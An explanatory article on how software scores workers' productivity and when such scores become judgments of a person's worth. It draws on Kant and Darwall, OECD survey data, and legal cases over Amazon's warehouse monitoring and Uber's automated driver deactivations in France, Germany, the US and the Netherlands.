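# Human worth and productivity scoring by AI systems

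## What it means to judge a person by productivity

Productivity scoring summarises a person's work in a number that measures how much they produce, how fast they work, or how well others rate the result. Employers, online platforms and public agencies now use software for much of the calculation, and they use the scores to help decide whom to pay more, discipline, dismiss or assist. Labour lawyers study the practice because it extends the power of employers. Philosophers have been interested in it for longer, because a number that describes someone's work can come to be treated as a measure of that person's worth.

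Suppose a clerk at an insurance company normally processes 40 claims a day. She catches pneumonia, returns to work before she has fully recovered, and manages only 30 a day for three weeks. Anyone can check in the company's records that her output fell. Her manager might go further and conclude that she is a poor worker, but the evidence for that evaluation is weak, because an infection caused the drop and her earlier record was good. The manager might also come to treat her as if she mattered less than her colleagues and her health, livelihood or side of the story deserved less weight. Most moral and legal traditions hold that no number of processed claims could justify that conclusion, even if she were bad at her job. Phrases such as "low performer" blur these distinctions because they can describe three bad weeks, a lasting lack of ability or a kind of person.

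Using software to measure workers' productivity is a form of *algorithmic management*, which is the use of software, with or without AI, to do some or all of a manager's work of assigning, monitoring, evaluating or disciplining. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses a similar definition. The term covers both a program that draws up the weekly rota and a system that grades every phone call with a language model.

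### How a score reaches a person

Six steps lie between the clerk's work and what happens to her because of it. First, the claims system logs when she opens and closes each file. Then somebody chooses a proxy, a quantity that is easy to count and stands in for what the company cares about. The insurer wants correct, fair and prompt settlements, but closed files per day are easier to count. An hour the clerk spends helping a bereaved customer through a form or training a new colleague lowers that number.

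A *productivity score* is a number that summarises a person's measured output, speed or rated quality of work. Suppose the insurer gives speed a weight of 0.7 and accuracy 0.3, that 40 claims a day counts as a speed of 100, and that 98% of the clerk's files are free of errors. In a normal week she scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 98 = 99.4. While she is ill her speed is 75, and she scores 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 98 = 81.9. If the company swapped the two weights, she would score 91.1 for the same three weeks of work. Someone at the company chooses the weights, so her score depends on that choice as well as on her work.

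A score of 81.9 means little until the employer compares it with something. The employer can use a *fixed standard*, a level of performance that everyone can meet at once. If the standard is 80, the clerk passes, even with pneumonia. Or the employer can use a *ranking*, which orders people against one another, so someone is always last. If the other nineteen clerks in her office stayed healthy and all scored above 85, she ranks last.

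The threshold is the line at which the comparison starts to have consequences. If the insurer flags the lowest tenth of the office's twenty clerks, it will flag two every time, even if all of them work a quarter faster next month. A fixed standard could flag nobody or the whole office, depending on what they did. But rankings cancel out difficulties that everyone shares. After a flood, when every claim takes twice as long, a fixed standard of 80 would fail clerks who were working as hard as ever, whereas their order might hardly change. In practice, the two methods can also overlap, since an employer that resets its fixed standard every week from the group's own results is using something close to a ranking.

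The last step is the consequence, such as a bonus, a warning, an offer of training or a dismissal. When a threshold sorts people into groups that get more, less or no help or protection from dismissal, the process is called *triage*, a term from the sorting of the wounded in military medicine. Triage can be based on need rather than productivity, as when an emergency ward treats the most urgent patient first. An agency that spends its budget on those likely to earn the most afterwards is instead sorting by *economic value*, which means what a person is expected to produce, earn or cost, expressed in money or a proxy for it.

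### Price, dignity and two kinds of respect

The philosophical vocabulary for the clerk's case comes largely from Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguishes things that have a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, from things that have *dignity*, which cannot. He says that skill and diligence in labour have a market price, while dignity belongs to morality and to human beings as creatures capable of it. On this account, it isn't degrading to pay a clerk a wage, or to pay more for 40 claims than for 30, because the wage is a price for labour. The error would be to treat that price as a measure of the person. Kant's rule against treating people merely as means also allows an employer to use a clerk's work, because the word "merely" rules out only treating her as nothing more than a means.

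Kant bases dignity on the capacity for moral reasoning, which leaves it unclear how infants or people with severe cognitive disabilities have it. Modern human rights documents avoid this problem by not requiring that capacity. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), for example, ascribes dignity to all human beings from birth. In this wider sense, dignity is the equal worth that every person is held to have, whatever they produce.

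But people also respect one another unequally, for doing things well. *Two Kinds of Respect*, a 1977 article by the American philosopher Stephen Darwall, addresses this apparent conflict by distinguishing recognition respect from appraisal respect. *Recognition respect* means giving proper weight, when deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person. Everyone can claim it, and nobody can earn more of it than anyone else. *Appraisal respect* is esteem for someone's excellence, either as a person or in some pursuit, and some people deserve more of it than others. One can therefore think, without contradiction, that all clerks deserve equal recognition respect and that some deserve more appraisal respect than others.

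Darwall also ties appraisal respect to character. People earn it through excellences that reflect how they conduct themselves, such as the care they bring to their work, and physical capacity alone counts for little. The insurer's score is therefore a doubtful guide even to esteem. Pneumonia slows diligent and idle workers alike, so a fall from 99.4 to 81.9 is very weak evidence of whether the clerk is diligent or idle.

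### Where a judgment of work becomes a judgment of the person

These distinctions show two places in the six steps where something can go wrong. One is the score. The log covers only three weeks, but the score is attached to the clerk's name, and it leaves out her illness unless someone has provided a place to record it. A manager who sees only 81.9 next to her name can easily read it as a trait and conclude that she is a poor worker, rather than that her output fell. This is a mistake of appraisal, and better information can correct it.

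The other place is the consequence, where the employer acts. Recognition respect concerns the weight a person gets in deliberation, so the test is what the employer took into account. An employer that dismisses the clerk without asking why her output fell has used the number to decide what she could expect as a person, including the chance to explain herself. So has one that uses her score to decide whose safety complaint to look into first, since her speed has no bearing on that. A harsh outcome does not by itself show disrespect. A small firm might hear her out, weigh the illness, look for lighter duties and still conclude that it cannot keep her on. She has lost her job, but her standing as a person counted in the decision. A firm might also keep her on the payroll and still disrespect her by ignoring everything she says.

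Software complicates the test because a threshold can trigger a consequence without anyone deliberating at that moment. Defenders of automatic rules can answer that people deliberated earlier, when they wrote the rule, and could have excluded weeks of illness. They can add that human managers often neglect to ask why someone slowed down, and that under a rule this neglect at least applies to everyone equally. The reply is that no rule-writer foresees every reason a person might have, so using a rule respects the people under it only if someone can reopen its results. Much therefore depends on which absences the rule excludes, whether the clerk learns of her score before it takes effect, and whether the person who hears her appeal can change the outcome.

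Comparing people can also imply a judgment of their worth, though more rarely. Unlike a ranking of clerks by files closed, which compares their work, a ranking of people by what they are likely to earn or cost over the rest of their lives compares the people themselves, by something very close to a price in Kant's sense. If that ranking then determines access to medical care or public help, which people need whether or not they work, those with lower economic value are treated as having a weaker claim to it.

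### How common the systems are

The widest international evidence on employers comes from the survey behind the OECD working paper. According to Stan (2026), *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, the polling company Ipsos questioned mid-level managers at 6,047 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States between June and August 2024. Each manager answered for a workplace of 20 or more people. Ipsos asked about 15 uses of software, which the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* groups into instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. The table gives the percentage of firms with each kind of tool, as reported by the OECD, by Stan and by *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a summary from TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

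| Software in use | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 uses | 90 | 79 | 40 |
| Any monitoring | 90 | 67 | 32 |
| Any evaluation | 90 | 35 | 11 |
| Monitoring the content or tone of conversations | 55 | 6 | 8 |
| Sanctioning poor performance | 67 | 4 | 1 |

The United States and Europe look alike in the top row but differ widely in the bottom row. Software that sanctions workers is common in American firms and rare in the four European countries. According to Stan, half of American workplaces and 7% of European ones have leaderboards, which show workers' rankings to their colleagues, and 83% of American workplaces and 13% of European ones use software that rewards good performance. Sanctions, rewards and leaderboards together account for at most 24 of the 35 percentage points in Europe's evaluation figure, so a good part of the rest must be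 firms whose software only sets targets.

Stan reports that the OECD attributes the gap to differences in regulation. The OECD brief is more tentative about why firms avoid the more sensitive tools, and mentions the attitudes of firms and workers, and dialogue between them, as well as the law. The survey is also a limited guide to current practice. Its fieldwork is more than two years old, and its definition includes partial automation, so a program that only prompts a manager to issue a warning can count as software for sanctions. Managers may also know that a tool exists without knowing how much it influences decisions.

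About 60% of the managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those who used them had at least one concern: 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% could not easily follow the software's logic. A manager who cannot easily follow that logic would have trouble telling whether the clerk was idle or had pneumonia.

On 14 October 2026 the European Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer, one of the European Union's regular opinion polls, on AI and algorithmic management in small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" firms. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42% already used such systems and another 21% planned to. Of the companies surveyed, 90% said that people took the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. The poll also found that 49% did not trust the technology for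 decisions about staff.

Reports of the poll differ on whether the 36% figure for monitoring performance and productivity is a share of all the firms interviewed (EUbusiness) or only of those that use the systems (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026). The second reading fits the other results better, because 47% reported using the tools for customer service, which cannot be a share of all firms if only 42% use them for anything. On that reading, roughly 15% of the firms in the poll monitor performance this way.

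Estimates for Europe as a whole vary widely. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, cites a 2024 survey of working conditions in which 42.3% of EU workers were subject to algorithmic management, from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. It also cites a survey of enterprises from the same year in which 14.5% of firms used it. The two figures do not directly conflict, because one counts workers and the other counts firms, large firms adopt the systems more often, and the surveys asked different questions. A percentage is therefore of little use here without its definition.

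### The question and the constraints on offer

The main question is when a measure of output becomes a judgment of a person's worth. This raises the practical question of whether the law should bar decision systems from ranking people by economic value. Lawmakers, unions and designers can choose from several kinds of constraint, which act at different steps between a person's work and the consequences they face for it.

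Some laws limit what data employers may collect or how they may process it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights over their personal data and restricts decisions with serious effects that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that an employer can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets. Other laws regulate the software. The EU's AI Act requires transparency and human oversight for certain employment systems it classes as high-risk, but it does not cover tools outside its definition of AI, and many scoring tools are simple programs. The EU's Platform Work Directive is more specific about oversight and review, but it covers only people who find work through apps. The OECD describes US regulation as a patchwork of agency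 enforcement and state and local rules.

Human review, in which a person checks a system's output before or after it takes effect, applies to the consequences of a score, as do laws that restrict the grounds for dismissal. Collective bargaining can affect any step, including the choice of proxy, if workers have a say before the employer installs the system. Employers can also change the design, for instance by replacing a ranking with a fixed standard or by leaving sick weeks out of the calculation. A ban on ranking people by economic value would go further than any of these measures, because it would apply even when the data are accurate and the reviewer is careful.

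## Amazon's warehouse rates

In its warehouses, Amazon uses one system for all six steps between a person's work and its consequences. Every item a worker scans creates a record, often hundreds an hour, compared with 40 a day for an insurance clerk who closes 40 files. Amazon also uses the gaps between scans. Data protection authorities in France and Germany have examined the system in detail, and a labour dispute in Baltimore revealed how it could lead to dismissal.

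### From a scan to a warning

Inspectors from the French data protection authority, the CNIL, visited two Amazon warehouses in November 2019, at Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar, where 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers handled orders. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on the decision that followed, Amazon assigns each worker who clocks in to a direct or an indirect task. Workers do the direct tasks, which are receiving, storing, picking and packing items, with a handheld scanner that displays instructions and reads barcodes. Indirect tasks, such as moving bins or training a new colleague, are harder to track with the scanner.

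A worker's rate is the number of items handled on a task divided by the hours spent on it, so a picker who scans 2,100 items in seven hours has a rate of 300 an hour. Amazon told the inspectors that it also tracked 43 quality indicators through the scanners. A supervisor could look up a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour and any interruptions, as raw data or as hourly, daily and weekly statistics. The system kept all this data for 31 days.

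If a scanner on a direct task sends no data for ten minutes, the software records idle time and shows it as a blue bar on the supervisor's dashboard. Amazon named three usual causes: a technical fault, a worker who has not mastered the task and needs help, and an excessive unauthorised break. Only the last is misconduct, but the bar looks the same in every case, so someone has to ask the worker what happened. Another indicator, latency, records gaps of between one and ten minutes around the start and end of shifts and breaks. Amazon argued that it needed latency data because supervisors cannot check in person whether thousands of people are at their stations.

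Amazon sent workers an "awareness letter" when they accumulated too much idle time or when their weekly performance fell by more than 10% from the week before. The letter led to a discussion about retraining, but Wolters Kluwer reports that disciplinary sanctions also followed such letters.

The 10% rule compares workers with their own recent pace, not with each other or a fixed standard, and this can produce odd results. Suppose a picker who usually manages 100 items an hour reaches 110 in a good week and then slips back to 98. That is a fall of 10.9%, enough for a letter, although 98 is only two items below the picker's usual rate. A colleague who slows by 5% every week for ten weeks ends up at about 60% of the original speed without ever getting a letter.

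### The Baltimore dismissals

In the United States, data of this kind led to dismissals. In 2018 a former employee of Amazon's Baltimore warehouse complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, that the dismissal was retaliation. A lawyer for Amazon replied in September that the worker had failed to meet productivity requirements. The lawyer wrote that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations automatically, "without input from supervisors". Two final written warnings, or six written warnings of any kind, within twelve months were enough for a termination notice. The Verge, a technology news site, published the letter in April 2019.

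The automation helped Amazon's defence, because a supervisor who had no part in a dismissal could not have used it to retaliate. But it also meant that, as the lawyer described the process, nobody had to ask why a worker's rate had fallen.

Amazon told The Verge that it had dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. The warehouse had about 2,500 full-time employees in 2019, so the dismissals equaled about 12% of that workforce. The risk for any one person was lower, because warehouse turnover is high and many more than 2,500 people probably worked there over those 13 months. But the figure leaves out anyone who resigned after a warning.

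Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system, and a spokesperson denied that anyone lost a job through an automatic process. Both accounts can be true if the software issued the notice and a supervisor could cancel it. The override protects workers only if supervisors use it, and Amazon did not say how often they did.

American warehouses also counted "time off task", the equivalent of the French idle time. In 2022, Vice published internal documents with the thresholds for Amazon's Staten Island warehouse. A worker who built up 30 minutes off task in one day could get a written warning, and Amazon could dismiss anyone who reached 120 minutes in a day, or 30 minutes on three days within a year. Three days of 30 minutes add up to less than 0.1% of a 2,000-hour working year.

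On 1 June 2021 Dave Clark, then head of Amazon's consumer business, announced that the company would average time off task over a longer period. He said the metric was mainly meant to find problems with the tools people use, and only secondarily to identify weak performers. Averaging helps a worker who has one bad day, since 30 minutes off task in a week of four shifts becomes seven and a half minutes per shift, but it doesn't help a worker who needs an extra eight minutes every day because of pregnancy or a bladder condition. Clark did not specify the new period or the new threshold.

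### Injuries

Unions and safety regulators argue that the pace of work at Amazon injures people. The main evidence comes from the work injury logs that American employers keep for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. Analysts use these logs to calculate the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers. They multiply the number of injuries by 200,000, the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year, and divide by the hours that people actually worked.

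The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of trade unions, found that Amazon's US warehouses had 6.6 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2022, compared with 3.2 at all other US warehouses. It counted an injury as serious if the worker had to take time off or move to lighter duties. Amazon employed 36% of the country's warehouse workers and accounted for 53% of their serious injuries.

In December 2024 the majority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions published the results of an 18-month investigation led by the committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 workers and examined injury logs and internal Amazon documents. They found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that in each of the previous seven years Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers at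 other companies' warehouses.

These two comparisons differ because Amazon is so large that its own injuries raise the industry average. By the union coalition's figures for 2022, the average for all warehouses was 0.36 × 6.6 + 0.64 × 3.2, or about 4.4 serious injuries per 100 workers. Amazon's rate was 1.5 times that average and 2.1 times the rate elsewhere. The second figure is a better measure of how Amazon differs from other employers.

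The committee's July 2024 interim report covered the busiest periods. During Amazon's annual Prime Day sale in 2019, its warehouses had an annualized rate of more than 10 recordable injuries per 100 workers. The rate was close to 45 when it included the minor injuries that Amazon did not have to report to OSHA.

Amazon called the December report factually wrong and accused Sanders of relying on outdated documents and unverifiable anecdotes. The company said that its injury rate had fallen by more than a quarter since 2019 and that it does not set fixed quotas. It also prefers comparisons with other large employers, which is somewhat reasonable because a large company with safety staff on site may record injuries that a small warehouse would miss. However, size alone cannot account for Amazon's higher rate. The Washington Post compared the 2020 logs of Amazon and Walmart, an even larger employer,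 and found 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon and 2.5 at Walmart.

It is harder to show that the rates cause the injuries, because Amazon's warehouses differ from others in layout, equipment and staff turnover as well as pace. In 2021 Washington State inspectors concluded that Amazon's monitoring and discipline of workers were directly connected to musculoskeletal disorders at its DuPont warehouse. Amazon contested the resulting citation and similar ones, and in 2024 an appeals judge rejected the state's case for lack of proof.

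The Senate staff found more direct evidence in Amazon's own research. In 2020 a team on a project called Soteria studied two measures that Amazon had taken early in the pandemic, one of which was to stop disciplining people for slow work. The team linked speed to injuries and recommended lasting changes, which senior managers declined to make. Amazon replied that a second team had reviewed the analysis and found it invalid. Pausing discipline is in principle a good test because the buildings and jobs stay the same, but so much else changed in 2020 that the result would need careful checking. A second project, Elderwand, estimated in 2021 that a worker could make about 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or 194 an hour, before the risk of back injury rose.

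Other research is consistent with an effect of pace on injuries but does not settle the matter. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by the economists Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran, studies robots that bring shelves to pickers in Amazon's warehouses so that the pickers do not have to walk to them. The robots were associated with a decrease of about 40% in severe injuries and a 77% increase in less severe ones, which the paper links to faster and more repetitive work. A University of Illinois Chicago survey of 1,484 Amazon workers, published in 2023, found that 41% had been injured at work and 69% had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. The researchers recruited people through social media advertisements, so workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

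Days after the Senate report, Amazon settled with OSHA over ergonomic hazards at ten of its sites. It paid $145,000 and agreed to take measures across the company to reduce such hazards.

### The French fine

Regulators in Europe approached the same kind of system through data protection law, which does not require them to prove an injury. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer that justifies processing workers' data by its own business needs must pass two tests. To produce a figure at all, it must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the workers' interests and rights must not outweigh it. The second test, data minimisation, limits how much data the employer holds, in how much detail and for how long. The employer must prove that it passes both.

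On 27 December 2023 the French regulator, CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large warehouses in France, €32 million. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the regulator accepted that Amazon's heavy constraints and high performance targets could justify the scanner system, but objected to three indicators and to the amount of data Amazon kept. In setting the fine, CNIL considered the scale of the monitoring, the thousands of people under continuous pressure, and the competitive advantage the monitoring gave Amazon. According to the law firm BCLP's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the fine equalled 3% of Amazon's turnover in France. That implies a turnover of about €1.1 billion, which can only be the logistics subsidiary's.

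Amazon disagreed with the fine (Insurance Journal, 2024) and appealed in March 2024. On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. The table compares the regulator's reasons for objecting to the three indicators with the court's reasons for accepting them, based on a report of the ruling by PPC Land, a marketing news site.

| Indicator | Trigger | Regulator, 2023 | Conseil d'État, 2025 |
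|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Worker scans an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one while storing goods | Amazon can monitor storage work to the nearest second | Helps Amazon find handling errors, sets no required speed and covers only one of the four direct tasks |
| Idle time | Scanner inactive for ten minutes or more | Workers may have to justify any interruption | Ignores shorter pauses and does not govern statutory breaks |
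| Latency under ten minutes | Scanner inactive for one to ten minutes | Workers may have to justify even very short stops | Covers only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks |

The "stow machine gun" indicator flags people who scan too fast, because Amazon considers a very short interval between scans a sign of a mistake or a safety risk. The court therefore had good grounds to find that it did not push anyone to hurry. During the proceedings, Amazon had told the regulator that it would stop using this indicator, raise the idle-time threshold to 30 minutes and keep data for only seven days. These changes were not in force when the inspectors came, so the regulator disregarded them when deciding whether Amazon had broken the law.

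The court considered when each indicator produces a signal, which is rarely, while the regulator gave more weight to the continuous observation needed to produce those signals. The software must time every scan to find two less than 1.25 seconds apart, and it must monitor every minute of a direct task to find a ten-minute gap. Under the court's approach, a company can record nearly everything as long as the alerts it draws from the record are narrow and have a clear purpose. The main limit is then on how long the company keeps the record.

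Amazon lost the part of the scanner case about data retention. The court held that Amazon broke the minimisation rule by keeping all the quality and productivity indicators for 31 days. Amazon had not shown why it needed each of them for that long to reassign workers, advise and support them, plan work or evaluate performance. The regulator had argued that supervisors could use live data for help and reassignment, and that statistics for each employee, such as weekly totals, would be enough for planning and appraisal. If a picker made 250 scans an hour in seven-hour shifts, Amazon would hold 38,500 timed scans on that person after 22 working days, while an appraisal might need four or five weekly totals.

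PPC Land reports that the court saw serious negligence in the retention of so much data. Three other breaches also stood, because Amazon did not contest them:

- It had failed to inform temporary workers properly about its privacy policy for staff.
- It had given inadequate information about video surveillance in two warehouses.
- It had not made access to the video software secure. The CNIL had found a weak password and an account that several people shared.

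Amazon asked the court to refer questions to the EU Court of Justice, but the court declined because it saw no reasonable doubt about the law. The EU court had already ruled on data minimisation in October 2024, in a case about advertising on Meta's social networks. According to *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024*, the annual report of the German regulator LfD Niedersachsen, that judgment requires companies to collect personal data only for as long as their purpose strictly requires.

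Under the French ruling, an employer can lawfully use a ten-minute idle alert if it defines the alert narrowly, but it must explain why it still needs the detailed data weeks later. The second requirement helps workers because a supervisor who can see only weekly totals has less evidence to use against them, and a single bad hour doesn't stand out. The ruling does not limit how high Amazon can set the rate.

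### Hannover and the insurance staff

Lower Saxony's data protection commissioner objected to Amazon's system before the French regulator did. At the company's warehouse in Winsen, scanners recorded which product went into which crate or shelf, and software linked each step to the worker's profile. In 2020 the commissioner banned Amazon from continuously collecting up-to-the-minute data on the quantity and quality of people's work. Amazon sued, and on 9 February 2023 the Hannover Administrative Court lifted the ban.

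The judges held part of the hearing in the warehouse. According to a legal newsletter from Germany's research network, DFN (2023), they accepted that Amazon needed live figures for each worker because performance varies considerably between people and areas. They reasoned that moving people around quickly prevents goods from piling up and helps Amazon meet its delivery guarantees. They also accepted that the data helped Amazon see who needed training and gave it an objective basis for feedback and promotions.

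The judges weighed this against the workers' right to decide who collects their data and why. They considered the intrusion moderate, since Amazon told workers about the monitoring and did not record their conversations or physical movements. They also found no unreasonable pressure on workers, because Amazon considered other skills and personal qualities in staffing decisions. Some employees testified that the monitoring was not a great burden and that they valued objective feedback and fair decisions.

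Their evidence deserves some weight, especially as the workers had not brought the case. But people who have stayed at a warehouse are a selective sample, and it is awkward to criticise an employer in open court. After the ruling, the commissioner, Barbara Thiel, still argued in LfD Niedersachsen's *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen* (2023) that the pressure to perform and conform outweighed Amazon's economic interest. The commissioner appealed to the Higher Administrative Court in Lüneburg, as CORRECTIV's *Nach Urteil zur Mitarbeiterkontrolle bei Amazon* reported, so the Hannover judgment was not final.

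Six years earlier, on 25 April 2017, the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, had ruled the opposite way on people whose job was much like the clerk's. An insurance group wanted to compile "workload statistics" on its claims staff. Its works council, the elected body that represents employees, could not agree with management on the terms, so a conciliation board imposed rules under which software would record, store and evaluate the individual steps of each person's work by quantity, throughout their working time.

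The court struck the rules down. It held that permanent recording of this kind put employees under constant pressure they could not escape and seriously intruded on their personality rights, which protect a person's dignity and freedom to develop. The insurer's interest in seeing how work was spread did not justify the intrusion.

### Why the results differed

The content of the data does little to explain the difference, since both employers counted work and did not monitor private conversations. If staying within the professional sphere was enough for Amazon, it should have been enough for the insurer.

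The employers' purposes differed more. Warehouse managers need to know within minutes that a packing line is falling behind, because unpacked goods block the people upstream. Insurance files can wait until the next day. An insurer that wants to share out work evenly can use periodic or group figures, so a permanent record of each person is much harder to justify as necessary. This distinction is sound for live data but much weaker for appraisals and promotions, which aren't urgent in either business. On that point, the French regulator's argument for weekly figures is stronger than the Hannover court's reasoning.

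The courts also disagreed about what makes pressure harmful. The Federal Labour Court treated permanent, inescapable observation as a serious intrusion in itself. The Hannover judges looked at how Amazon used the figures, and were reassured that the figures alone did not decide anyone's career. A worker at Winsen whose rate falls may feel the same anxiety as one of the insurer's clerks, but the weight a court gives that anxiety depends on which view it takes. The Hannover judges' main reason for dismissing the pressure would no longer apply if a warehouse used the process that Amazon's lawyer described in Baltimore, in which warnings and terminations needed no supervisor.

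The procedural differences between the cases also mattered. In the insurance case, the works council challenged rules that would bind the staff, while in the Hannover case Amazon challenged a regulator's blanket ban and could win by showing that some continuous collection was justified. Individual workers were not parties in either case.

The legal basis for the Hannover ruling has since weakened. The judges applied a general clause in Germany's Federal Data Protection Act that lets employers process data if employment requires it. According to LfD Niedersachsen's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, the Federal Labour Court found on 8 May 2025 that this clause was too vague to meet the GDPR's requirements and could not serve as a legal basis. Amazon would not necessarily lose, because a court can weigh the interests in a similar way under the GDPR itself, as DFN pointed out. German regulators have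 asked for years for an employee data law with clearer rules. A government draft lapsed at the end of 2024, and LfD Niedersachsen heard nothing further in 2025 after a briefing in June.

### Quota laws in the United States

All these rulings concern records, but several American states have tried to regulate the pace that employers demand. California's law, in force since January 2022, covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. These employers must give each worker a written description of every quota and of the penalties for missing it. A worker who believes a quota has led to a violation of the law can ask for 90 days of their own work-speed data. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents people from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules.

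In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas, citing 59,017 violations at warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no quotas to disclose because it evaluated workers against their peers. The commissioner rejected this argument and described the peer system as exactly the kind of practice the law was meant to prevent.

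The dispute depends on the difference between a fixed standard and a ranking. An employer can write down a fixed standard in advance, but when workers are compared with their peers, nobody knows at the start of a shift how many items will be enough, since that depends on how fast everyone else works. If the law did not cover such comparisons, an employer could avoid disclosure by choosing the method that leaves workers knowing less about what is expected of them.

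New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. Minnesota and Washington also define quotas broadly enough to include systems that divide a worker's minutes into time on and off task, as Amazon does in addition to setting rates. A federal bill introduced in 2024 did not pass in that Congress.

None of these laws sets a maximum number of items per hour. The ban on quotas that cut into breaks limits the rate only indirectly, because workers must be able to meet the quota in the time left after breaks. For example, a quota of 2,850 items in a ten-hour shift with half an hour of rest breaks requires 300 items an hour. If a picker also needs two six-minute toilet visits, the pace rises to about 306. The employer would have to lower the quota if a picker could not reach it without skipping a visit. But if most pickers can manage 306, the quota is probably lawful, even if a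 year at that pace hurts their backs and wrists.

Safety law could in theory limit quotas, since employers may not enforce a quota that stops workers from complying with safety rules. But the United States has had no federal ergonomics standard since Congress repealed one in 2001, and the Washington State case shows how hard it is for a regulator to prove that pace itself is a hazard. Minnesota links quotas and safety most directly, by requiring the state to open an investigation if a warehouse's injury rate is at least 30% above its industry's average. Because Amazon's own injuries raise that average, its warehouses are less likely to reach the threshold than those of a smaller company with the same safety record relative to its competitors.

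## Uber's automatic deactivation of drivers

Uber, whose app matches passengers with drivers, asks passengers to rate their rides and uses software to look for signs of cheating. Between 2018 and 2022, a driver in Europe could have their account suspended or closed because of low ratings or suspected cheating. Platforms call this *deactivation*, and it ends the worker's income from the account. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because software had made such decisions alone.

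### How a driver lost an account

Uber's fraud software inferred drivers' intentions from what the app recorded. In the Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling names two triggers: detours that looked like attempts to inflate the fare, and trips that a driver seemed to have accepted without meaning to complete. The data alone can't confirm either suspicion. A driver who goes around a closed bridge may record the same route as one who is trying to inflate the fare, and a driver who cancels because the passenger has two toddlers and no child seats looks like one who never meant to complete the trip. Amazon's idle-time bar had the same weakness, but a supervisor could ask the worker about it before any action was taken, whereas Uber's system suspended the account first.

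Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the low ratings persisted, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators.

Four drivers in an Amsterdam court case each received a message that Uber had deactivated their account for fraud. Uber told all four that the decision was final. Only one of the messages described the conduct in question, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. The court saw no evidence that Uber had asked the other three drivers for their side.

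### What a star rating measures

Passengers rate drivers from one to five stars, and a driver's rating is the average. This is a productivity score based on rated quality instead of speed, and a minimum rating is a fixed standard. Ratings are useful because passengers see dangerous driving and rudeness that no manager is there to see, and because an average over hundreds of strangers is harder to distort than one supervisor's opinion.

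A driver can lose their account over ratings that many passengers probably meant as praise. Suppose a platform removes drivers whose average falls below 4.6. If every passenger gives four stars, which is a good mark in a film review, the driver averages 4.0 and loses the account. If passengers give only four or five stars, the driver falls below the threshold once more than 40% of them choose four.

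Star ratings also reflect things that drivers do not control, such as traffic, the fare and passengers' prejudices. A driver might average 4.8 among most passengers but have an accent that leads the other 6% to give one star regardless of the ride. The overall rating would be 0.94 × 4.8 + 0.06 × 1, or about 4.57, which is low enough for deactivation. In *Discriminating Tastes* (2017), Rosenblat, Levy and colleagues pointed out that American law forbids employers to dismiss people for their race, but a company that relies on customers' ratings can act on the customers' bias without being biased itself.

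Racial bias in customer ratings depends partly on the rating scale. Botelho, Jun and colleagues, in *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (2025), studied a home-services platform that replaced five stars with a thumbs up or down. Non-white workers had received lower ratings than white workers under the star scale, and the gap disappeared after the change. A mildly prejudiced customer can easily give four stars instead of five, but is less likely to give a good job a thumbs down.

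### The fine and Uber's reply

The Dutch case began in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French regulator in 2020 on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

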